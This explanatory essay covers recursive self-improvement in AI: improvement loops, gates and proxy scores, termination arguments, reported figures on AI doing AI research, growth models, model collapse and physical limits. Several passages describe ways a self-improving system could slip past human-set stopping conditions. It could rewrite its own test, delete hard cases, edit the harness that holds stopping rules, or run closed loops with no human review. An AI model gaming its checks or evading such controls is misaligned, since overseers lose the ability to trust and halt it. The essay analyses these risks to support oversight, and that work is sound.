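# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems: why human-defined stopping conditions matter

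## Recursive self-improvement and how much of it happens today

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the machinery that produces improvements, so each round of work can help the next. Mathematicians and computer scientists discussed the idea in the 1960s as a possible route to machines far more capable than people, but it remained theoretical for decades. In 2026, some of the largest AI companies published figures on how much of their own programming and research their models now do. An AI that helps design better AI can repeat the process, so what ends the repetition has become a practical question.

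Companies disagree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some developers count any contribution by AI to the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for AI that does all the work without humans. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which meets the looser definition.

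### One round of an improvement loop

An improvement loop is the repeated cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it. Suppose that a shop has a program which puts lists of order numbers in ascending order, and that the program can edit the text of its own sorting routine. The owner wants faster sorting. In each round the program does four things:

1. It writes a new version of the routine.
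2. It runs that version on 1,000 stored lists, compares each result with the right answer, and times the whole run.
3. It keeps the new version if all 1,000 results are right and the run took less time than before. Otherwise it throws the new version away.
4. It starts again from whichever version it now holds.

The *objective* is the quantity or task the loop has to improve, here the speed of correct sorting. The *gate* is the test or reviewer that accepts or rejects each proposed change, here steps 2 and 3. The *true score* is how good a system really is by the standard its designers care about. In the shop, it is how quickly and accurately the program will sort the real lists, including next year's. Nobody can measure this directly, since most of those lists do not exist yet, so the gate relies on a *proxy score*, a measurable stand-in for the true score. Here the proxy score is based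 on the time taken to sort the stored lists, with a shorter time giving a higher score.

The proxy score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose none of the 1,000 stored lists contains the same number twice, but real lists sometimes do, because an order can go out in two parcels. One very fast way to sort is to tick off each number on a long checklist and then read the ticked numbers back in order. This method loses every duplicate, but the gate still accepts it, the proxy score jumps, and parcels go missing. Somebody may catch a single bug like this. *Drift* is a slower version of the problem, in which the true score falls over several rounds while the proxy score rises.

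A *stopping condition* is any rule or fact that ends the loop, whether built in, natural or imposed by people. One type is a *budget*, a limit fixed in advance on rounds, computing power, money or time. The owner might allow fifty rounds, for example, or two hours of computer time. The loop might also end because there is no faster routine left to find. Developers of large AI models have added another type, the *capability threshold*, which is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or halt.

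The word "recursive" comes from programming, where a recursive procedure is one that calls itself. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, splits a list in half, applies merge sort to each half, and merges the results. The splitting ends when a list has one item, because that list is already in order and the procedure returns it unchanged. The one-item list is the *base case*, which a recursive procedure handles without calling itself again.

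By this standard, the shop's program is not recursively self-improving. It gets faster at sorting but no better at writing sorting routines. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws the same distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), where he writes that a recursively self-improving system must get "better at getting better". The shop's program would qualify if it could also rewrite the part of itself that generates new routines, and if the rewritten part then generated better ones.

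### Three processes under one name

Researchers use the term "self-improvement" for processes that differ greatly in ambition. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and say that the terms "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" hide these differences.

The mildest process is output revision, in which a language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and writes a better one. The model itself stays the same, and the gain disappears when the conversation ends. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Almost every new system in the survey therefore ties the criticism to some external check, such as running the code.

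Other systems make lasting changes to their own code or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), judged against a fixed test. A model may train on data it generated, or an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) may edit the software around it. Chen and colleagues put this in the same class as the revision of output. They call the class bounded self-refinement because in both cases an external standard stays fixed while the system changes, and they describe it as convergent.

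A system may also be able to revise the test. If the shop's program could edit the 1,000 stored lists, it might add lists with repeated numbers, which would bring the proxy score closer to the true one. It might equally delete every list that slows it down. Either edit could produce a higher score on the new test, but scores from before and after the edit would no longer measure the same thing. The survey calls this open-ended recursive self-improvement. It has "no fixed external anchor", and Chen and colleagues call it divergent in principle.

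A system that can rewrite the machinery it uses to improve itself, but cannot change the test it faces, would be recursive by Yampolskiy's definition and bounded by the survey's. This combination matters because it leaves people one fixed point, the test, in a process where everything else may change.

### Who checks the changes

Loop closure is how far the loop runs without a person reviewing its changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

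- **Human in the loop.** A person reviews each change. The shop's owner reads every new sorting routine before the program may use it.
- **Human on the loop.** An automatic test supplies the verdict on each change, while people audit the results and decide what goes into use. The program works through the night, and in the morning the owner looks over the winner and installs it or does not.
- **Closed loop.** The system generates, validates and applies its own changes, and no person reviews them. The owner finds out about a new routine, if at all, from the parcels.

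Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey describe bounded self-refinement with a human on the loop. Closed loops are rare in every category, and Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential combination to be a closed loop in which the system rewrites its own definition of "better". In work on revising output, researchers gave up on having models criticise themselves unaided and returned to external checks, with people auditing the outcome. The survey describes this as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

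This is a rough survey of published research. Its search favoured recent papers, 74% of them from 2026. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, and a single annotator corrected them. The larger limitation is that companies choose what to publish, so the most advanced loops may well be the least visible. Companies do state where they would draw a line. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, draws it at the closed loop, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). His reason is that the company is uncertain about alignment, meaning whether its models reliably act as people intend.

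### From Good's argument to working systems

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that machines could recursively improve themselves in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

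The argument shows that such a machine could design a better one, but not how much better, how fast, or through how many generations. It also starts the loop very late, with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything.

Later writers proposed earlier starting points for self-improvement. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used "seed AI" to mean an initial, possibly modest program that people design to understand and rewrite itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. When Yampolskiy reviewed the subject in 2015, recursive self-improvement was still "a purely theoretical concept" with no known working example.

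That review also described a halfway stage, in which human scientists use steadily improving software to build better AI. Yampolskiy called this indirect recursive improvement, and hesitated to call it *self*-improvement because the scientists themselves stay the same. This fairly describes what AI companies do now. People and models across a company work together to build better models, and the models' share of the work is growing.

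### How much of the loop companies have automated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives a detailed account from inside an AI developer. As of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent.

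Output per engineer at Anthropic barely changed from 2021 to 2024, then rose sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the best model then available as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also somewhat too high, partly because other research has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

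One of Anthropic's tests closely resembles the shop's program. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it is a poor guide to the speed of real training runs. The comparison between models is more informative and shows very rapid progress on work where people have fixed both the objective and the gate.

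In a less tightly specified project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

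Claude also now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic tried this reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have flagged about one in three of the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. A company in that position can limit AI development to the pace of its human reviewers, or it can give the model more of the reviewing, which further reduces human involvement in the loop.

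The company returned to the subject in September with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes to track how much AI research AI itself performs. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported the results for the Associated Press. In August Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, against none in February. To "lead" here means to complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large pieces under close human direction. (The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the larger presumably includes the smaller.)

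OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents still needed a good deal of steering. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks (measured by how long a person would take) that they completed successfully had required at least one human intervention.

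Most of these figures measure effort, such as lines, hours and shares of tasks, and don't show whether each round of improvement helps the next. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying that question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, with some 80% of the speed-up tentatively credited to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the estimate, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Still,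 a doubling that comes mainly from AI would mean that AI development already feeds back on itself to some degree, with people still involved. A summary of the assessment by Globaia notes that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

People have mainly kept the job of choosing the direction of research. Anthropic says its staff are still better at picking the problems worth working on, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and knowing when to give up on an approach. To gauge how long that advantage might last, the company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the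 researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The models did much worse on 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, winning only about 20% of the time.

In OpenAI's records, too, high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that its coding agents produce. According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

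## The argument that self-improvement has no built-in stopping point

One argument for human-set stopping conditions takes its terms from programming. *AI Stopping Point* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives a popular version. The blogger writes that "self reference can go on forever without a base case" and asks what stops an AI that improves itself. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot replies that people normally set the stop, through goals, tests and limits on resources. Neither the blogger nor the chatbot is an authority, but the reasoning is persuasive at first sight, and its gaps are easier to see with the steps laid out:

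1. A recursive procedure ends only if every call moves it towards a base case.
2. The instruction "design a better designer" names no base case, because "better" means better than the current system, and each new system becomes the current one.
3. So the loop does not end itself.
4. Something outside must end whatever does not end itself, and today only people set such ends.

### Counting down to a base case

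The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. Because 4! equals 4 × 3!, a program can compute it by calling itself on the next number down, provided the programmer specifies that 1! is 1. The call for 4 waits for the call for 3, which waits for the call for 2, which waits for the call for 1. That last call returns 1 immediately, and the program then works back up through the postponed multiplications.

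Without the base case, the calls would continue through 0, −1 and −2 until the computer ran out of memory. A base case works only if the calls reach it. If the same program starts at 2.5, it calls itself on 1.5, then 0.5, then −0.5, skipping the base case at 1.

"Moves towards a base case" is therefore too loose a requirement. In *Proving Program Termination*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko trace the exact one to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1949 that a program can be shown to end by finding a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Whole numbers from zero upwards are the usual choice, since a countdown from 500 can take at most 500 steps. Fractions don't work, because a sequence such as 1, ½, ¼ can keep falling without reaching zero.

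The right quantity can be hard to spot. Suppose a player has a bag of red and blue tokens, and in each round either swaps a red token for a blue one or takes a blue one out. The number of tokens does not fall in every round, and the number of blue ones sometimes rises. But if each red token is worth two points and each blue one is worth one, the total falls by exactly one every round. A bag that starts with ten red tokens and five blue ones will be empty after 25 rounds, whatever the player chooses.

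Somebody who missed the points system might have thought the game could go on forever. It is the same mistake to conclude that a process does not end itself because its description names no base case. Every loop that ends has some quantity that runs down, even if it is only the number of rounds left, and people may not have noticed that quantity. Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will finish. Cook and colleagues complain that many people make a similar mistake about this result, wrongly concluding that nobody can ever prove that a program will finish. Automatic tools now prove this for programs as large as Windows device drivers, and return "unknown" when they fail.

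The instruction to design a better designer does not guarantee that the process will end. The first two premises can support only this claim, not the stronger one that the process will never end.

### An improvement loop is iteration

The word "recursive" is also misleading. The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, in an online edition from Source Academy, distinguishes recursive processes from iterative ones. A recursive process builds up a chain of postponed operations, like the waiting multiplications above. An iterative process keeps a fixed number of current values, updates them by a fixed rule, and has an "(optional) end test". A program can also compute 4! iteratively, with a running product and a counter. It repeatedly multiplies the product by the counter and adds one to the counter, then stops when the counter passes 4.

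An improvement loop looks much more like the second process. Version 7 of a system does not wait for version 8 to return a result, and the loop carries forward only the current version and its score. One complication is that recursive self-improvement can change the rule that produces the next version. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) handles this by counting the improver among the parts each round may update, along with the problem-solver and the evaluator. The computer then follows one fixed rule, which is to run the current improver.

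So the first premise should be about whether there is an end test that eventually comes true, not whether there is a base case. A missing end test is not necessarily a defect. Thermostat software, for example, has none and runs until somebody switches it off.

Iteration also makes self-improvement easier to stop from outside. If someone interrupts the loop between rounds, the current version is complete and ready to use, and they lose only what later rounds would have added. Interrupting the recursive factorial halfway would leave a list of multiplications still to do and no answer.

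### A test with 500 tasks

In practice, some evaluator always defines "better", as Chen and colleagues stress in their survey, and that definition can include a stopping point. The second premise overlooks this by treating "better" as if it needed no definition. For example, the instruction "Write down a whole number larger than the last one" can be followed forever. Adding "but no larger than 500" makes the process end, even though each step is still relative to the current number.

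Suppose an AI system writes software, and its gate is a test of 500 programming tasks. The gate accepts a new version only if it solves more tasks than the current one. The number of unsolved tasks is then the kind of quantity Turing asked for, because it is a whole number that cannot go below zero and every accepted change lowers it by at least one. The gate can therefore accept at most 500 changes, or at most 80 if the system starts with 420 tasks solved. This limit holds however capable the system becomes and however much of itself it rewrites, as long as the test and the gate stay the same.

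The guarantee depends on details of the gate that are easy to get wrong. A gate that also accepts ties could swap two equally good versions back and forth forever. Scores also vary by chance, because a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the gate compares each new version with the highest score on record, the limit of 500 still holds. If it instead retests the current version alongside each new one, lucky runs can let two versions replace each other in turn.

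A maximum score is not enough by itself. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, consider a quality score that runs from 0 to 1 and a loop that raises it in every round. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available at the start:

gain 1 + gain 2 + gain 3 + … ≤ 1 − starting score

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero, but they need not reach it. A system that starts at 0.5 and closes half the remaining gap to 1 each time will go to 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on without end. To force a halt, the gate has to require a minimum gain. If that minimum is 0.01, a system that starts at 0.5 can pass at most 50 times. The programming test already has a minimum gain, because it gives no partial credit for a task.

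The shop's sorting program also has a guaranteed end, because the gate times each run with a clock that ticks in whole units. If the first run takes 900 milliseconds and the clock counts milliseconds, the gate can accept at most 900 changes. If the clock counts nanoseconds, the limit rises to 900 million, so the owner would be unwise to wait for the loop to end by itself.

### Where the guarantee gives out

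The limit of 500 applies to accepted changes, not to attempts. A system that has solved 430 tasks and cannot find further improvements will keep writing new versions, testing them and discarding them. A system that has solved all 500 will do the same, even though no improvement is possible.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The procedure would still keep repeating unless it included an instruction to quit when nothing changes. Even with that instruction, someone has to decide how long the program should search for an improvement before it quits.

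In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) state formally that a search for an improvement is certain to finish if the number of proposals and the time spent evaluating each one are both limited. Both limits are necessary, because a single proposed program might run forever. With 1,000 proposals, 500 tasks and a limit of one minute per task, testing takes at most 30 million seconds, or about 347 days on one computer. These limits don't guarantee that the test picks out real improvements, and Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic test can always do so for unrestricted programs.

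A designer can guarantee that the loop stops without fixing the total number of proposals in advance. If the loop quits after 100 rejections in a row, each of the 500 possible acceptances takes at most 100 proposals and the final run of rejections takes 100 more, so the loop must finish within 50,100 proposals. This guarantee requires both the top score and the limit on consecutive rejections, since neither is enough alone.

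All this assumes that the test doesn't change. Developers tend to replace a test once their systems score near the top, because it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Suppose the programming system has reached 490, and its developers introduce 500 harder tasks, of which it solves 60. The number of unsolved tasks rises from 10 to 440, so the gate can accept up to 440 further changes. Each test limits how many changes the gate can accept, but there is no overall limit if developers keep introducing new tests.

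AI systems, as well as people, can now create new tests. Chen and colleagues found at least five lines of work in 2026 in which the evaluator develops alongside the system it evaluates. In one, a system generates tests for its code and improves the tests and the code together. Another round of improvement can then begin without anyone deciding that it should.

### What the "self" is, and what lies outside it

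A recursive procedure calls *itself*, but it is not obvious that a self-improving AI does. Yampolskiy notes that most of the code may change from one generation to the next, and asks what "self" could then refer to. One suggestion is to call the process "recursive source-code improvement" instead, and to say that each system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

A stopping condition can fail when each version of a system replaces the last. Suppose a designer writes "stop after 50 rounds" into the first version, with a counter that starts at zero. The first version builds a second with the same rule and a new counter, also at zero. The second builds a third in the same way. Every version follows the rule, and the loop never ends. To prevent this, the counter has to be stored somewhere that the rounds do not replace. Yampolskiy raises the related question of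 whether some parts of such a system, such as its goals or the module that verifies changes, must stay the same through every generation.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares a loop with no outside input to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that for improvement to continue "something has to generate a signal, and something has to change that signal". The essay cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and failed to start over when an approach was clearly not working. This is a good reason to doubt that a closed loop would keep improving, but not to expect that it would stop, since agents can keep running while they repeat themselves.

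If the signal comes from tests that people wrote, it is also unclear whether those people are part of the system. The tests and budgets are outside the system if it includes only the model, but inside it if it includes the whole company, in which case the loop does have a built-in stopping point. The claim that something "outside" must end the loop therefore means little until someone defines the system's boundary.

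*SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping self-improving systems within safety constraints, shows how blurred the line between a built-in stopping point and an added one can be. It includes a hard stopping rule that halts the process immediately if a round breaks several critical constraints. The rule is part of the software but not part of the instruction to improve. It doesn't guarantee that the process will end, because a loop that never breaks the constraints never triggers it. The rule's location may also matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues count stopping rules as part of the harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent, and point out that the agent itself may be able to edit the harness.

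The evidence mostly supports the argument that people set the stopping points today. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, is among the most ambitious self-improving systems yet built, but Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that it still depends on external benchmarks and criteria that people designed. The claim that only people can stop self-improvement is too strong, however, because hardware, electricity and money can run out without anybody choosing a limit, and a capable system might decline to build its successor.

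The word "must" in the fourth premise also reflects an unstated preference, since logic doesn't require a loop to end. People need a stopping condition if they want the loop to end at a point they choose. Yampolskiy, for example, wished in 2015 for a seed AI that would improve itself to a set level, then pause and wait for instructions. He listed whether such a process could be paused at any chosen point as a question still to investigate.

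### Stopping, growth and acceleration

People who hear that a loop "does not stop by itself" often picture it growing without limit, and ever faster. Yampolskiy's definition encourages this. It describes a truly recursive system as one that escapes diminishing returns, makes larger improvements as time goes on, and is therefore open-ended. But these properties can come apart, as some simple patterns of gains show:

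| Gain in each round | Do the gains end? | Does the total grow without limit? | Do the gains get larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 12.5, … | No | No, it stays below 100 | No |
| 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … | No | Yes, but reaching 10 takes 12,367 rounds | No |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … on the 500-task test, from zero | Yes, in round nine | No | Yes |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … with no top score | No | Yes | Yes |

A self-improvement loop that accelerates on a fixed test reaches its end sooner. A loop can also run forever without any overall improvement. Suppose three game-playing programs are like rock, paper and scissors, where each beats one of the others and loses to the third. A rule that accepts any program able to beat the current champion could cycle through them indefinitely. Each new champion would beat the one before, but the third replacement would be the original program.

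The four-step argument concerns only whether self-improvement stops. It does not establish that growth is unlimited, and neither do the formal results. Chen and colleagues insist that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims, and Lu's theory gives one reason. For any fixed set of information and other resources, there is a set of yes-or-no problems that some program with those resources could solve, given enough time. An agent that redesigns its own improver is still a program with those resources, and so is anything it builds, so repeating the process never takes it beyond that set of problems.

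This limit is less reassuring than it sounds because it does not restrict speed or memory. A system could go from solving a problem in a century to solving it in a second and still remain in the set. Lu states explicitly that the theory sets no ceiling on practical improvement.

The argument for unlimited growth also rests on an unproved assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers argued by induction that if each AI can build one slightly more capable than itself, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. Yampolskiy explains that this proof assumes an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first system, but if the increases shrink quickly enough, the series levels off. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call the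 strongest kind of self-improvement "potentially" unbounded.

Whether progress accelerates is a separate, empirical question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it by weighing recursive gain, which is how much a stronger AI raises the productivity of later research, against the rate at which further improvement becomes harder as capability advances. Feedback also takes time to arrive, and human review or a shortage of computing power for experiments can offset part of the gain. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace is evidence about this balance, but it doesn't show whether anything would stop the process.

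### Logic and fact in the argument

Part of the argument is logical and will hold however capable systems become. A loop is certain to end only if some quantity in it must run out, and the instruction "design a better designer" does not by itself include one. The instruction therefore does not guarantee an end, but this does not mean that the loop will run forever, grow or speed up.

Whether a particular self-improvement loop must end depends on its gate and its budget, and anyone who can inspect them can often work out the answer with simple arithmetic. It remains an open question whether designers could keep getting better indefinitely if nobody capped the score. People set most of the stopping conditions for the systems of 2026, but that would change if systems that already write some of their own tests also came to set their own budgets.

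## Whether the loop would run out by itself

An improvement loop can also end because it runs out of improvements. Good ideas may become too hard to find, experiments too expensive, or the hardware too slow. If such a limit were certain to arrive early, people would have less need to set stopping conditions. Economists who study research have a simple model of how progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

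### A growth model for software that does research

Let A be the level of an AI company's software, meaning how much useful work its algorithms get out of each chip. Once AI systems can do research as well as people, a higher A also means more research, because the company can run more copies of its AI researcher on the same machines. The standard model is then

dA/dt = k · A^(1+λ−β)

The left side is the speed at which the software improves, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent combines two opposing effects. The first, λ (lambda), is the returns to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. Usually λ is below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The second, β (beta), is how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same effort produces a percentage improvement smaller by a factor of 2^β.

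Individual improvements can be small. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent whose algorithmic changes cut language model training time by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 cuts of that size. If β is high, the later ones will be much harder to find than the first.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, k · A^(λ−β). This rises with A if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and λ is 0.8:

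| β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 17 months | 24 months | 23 years | 75 years |

When β is 0.3, progress accelerates so much that infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. No real system can become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then, but it doesn't show when. When β is 0.8, growth is exponential. When β is 1.3, progress slows down but never stops. A higher β would slow it further, but no value of β sets a limit on how good software can get, so anyone who thinks there is one has to add it to the model as an assumption.

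Shrinking gains are not evidence of a ceiling, because the total can grow without limit even as each gain gets smaller. Gains of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on always total less than 2, but gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually pass any limit, because the third and fourth add more than ½, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Both sequences start with 1 and ½, so a company whose second round brought half the gain of its first could not tell which sequence it was in.

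Nobody has measured λ and β well enough to tell which case applies to AI. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who found that λ may exceed β, though their evidence was imperfect and varied between fields.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

The model so far treats research as pure labour, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company has a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers may be left waiting for their experiments to run.

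How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two are equally important to begin with, and a company multiplies its research labour by 100 without buying any chips. Its effective research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, the effort does not quite double, and no amount of extra labour could make it do so.

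Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, only part of λ counts, so with equal weights λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find. They consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

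Even a severe bottleneck would not end the loop. With σ below 1 and β above zero, the software still improves, but more and more slowly. The analysis also holds computing power fixed, whereas the world's supply of AI chips is growing quickly.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. They compared wages with the cost of renting chips. When labour becomes more expensive relative to computing power, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy more computing power per employee. The strength of that response gives an estimate of σ.

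Two versions of the calculation gave opposite results. The baseline version counts raw computing power. Computing power became dramatically cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. By this estimate, labour can readily replace computing power, and a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion.

The alternative version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its latest models. Because the models grew quickly, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power got cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

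Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that the estimate based on this assumption "could be badly wrong". The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. A different method gave a σ of 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

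The disagreement is partly about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 tests for the price of one. The bottleneck would ease if AI systems became better than people at these predictions. The evidence so far is mixed. For example, the safety method that Anthropic's research agents developed did not carry over cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

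### Models that learn from their own output

A loop might also run short of information. Suppose a model learns to write customer letters from real examples, and one in a hundred of those mentions a lost parcel. The model writes 100 letters, and the next model trains only on these. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions a lost parcel, in which case neither the next model nor any of its successors will ever write about one. If three letters mention lost parcels, the next model will write about them too often. The share changes at random from one generation to the next until it reaches zero or 100%, and in this simple version it ends at zero 99 times out of 100.

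Researchers call this model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and larger samples delay the loss without preventing it. The computer scientist Hector Zenil has argued formally that language models must degrade when they train on their own output without an outside signal.

The condition about an outside signal is essential. If every generation also trains on some real letters, lost parcels can reappear in the output. A reliable check on the model's output can also help. When a model writes 10,000 attempted proofs and a proof checker keeps the valid ones, the next model gets information the first one lacked about which attempts were right. Chen and colleagues report that self-training works for code and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but degrades where nothing can check them. In their survey, the systems with the strongest checks also show the strongest self-improvement.

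Revising text without a check has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model revised drafts of literary translations, covering nine language models and seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. They brought the text closer to how the revising model usually writes and did less to correct the draft's errors.

Model collapse therefore limits closed loops that lack a reliable check. It does not apply in this form to the loops that AI companies run, which have tests, human-written problems and a steady supply of new data. Collapse also does not necessarily end a loop. The loop would keep getting worse unless a check detected the damage, in which case it would keep its last good version and go on rejecting new ones.

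According to Lu's result, a system that only revises itself, without new information or other resources, cannot expand the set of problems it could ever solve, known as its computational class. This limit is far looser than model collapse because it allows unlimited time. For example, a 1980s home computer with enough extra memory is in the same class as a modern data centre.

### Physical limits on runaway growth

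Physics might still rule out the most extreme outcome. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define a runaway as capability that becomes infinite, or improves infinitely fast, within a finite time. Writing I for capability, they show that this must happen if the speed of improvement is always at least a · I^p, where a is a positive constant and p is greater than 1. The runaway then comes no later than

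T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1))

where I₀ is the starting capability. In the growth model p is 1+λ−β, so the β of 0.3 in the table makes p equal to 1.5, and the formula gives the same 41 months. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, there is no runaway.

One way to understand the condition is to add up the time each further unit of capability takes. The system gets through infinitely many units before a fixed date if and only if the total is finite. A maximum speed of improvement makes the total infinite, because every unit then takes at least some minimum time.

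Jafari and colleagues look for such a maximum in power supply, cooling, memory and data transfer rates. Landauer's limit, for instance, is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A data centre drawing a gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second, whatever software it runs. Today's chips use far more energy per bit than this minimum, so computation could grow a great deal before reaching the limit.

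A limit on computation limits capability only if there is also a limit on how much each operation can contribute. Better software gets more out of each operation, so capability can rise even while computation is limited. The limit on computation must also stay fixed, but a company can raise it by building a second data centre.

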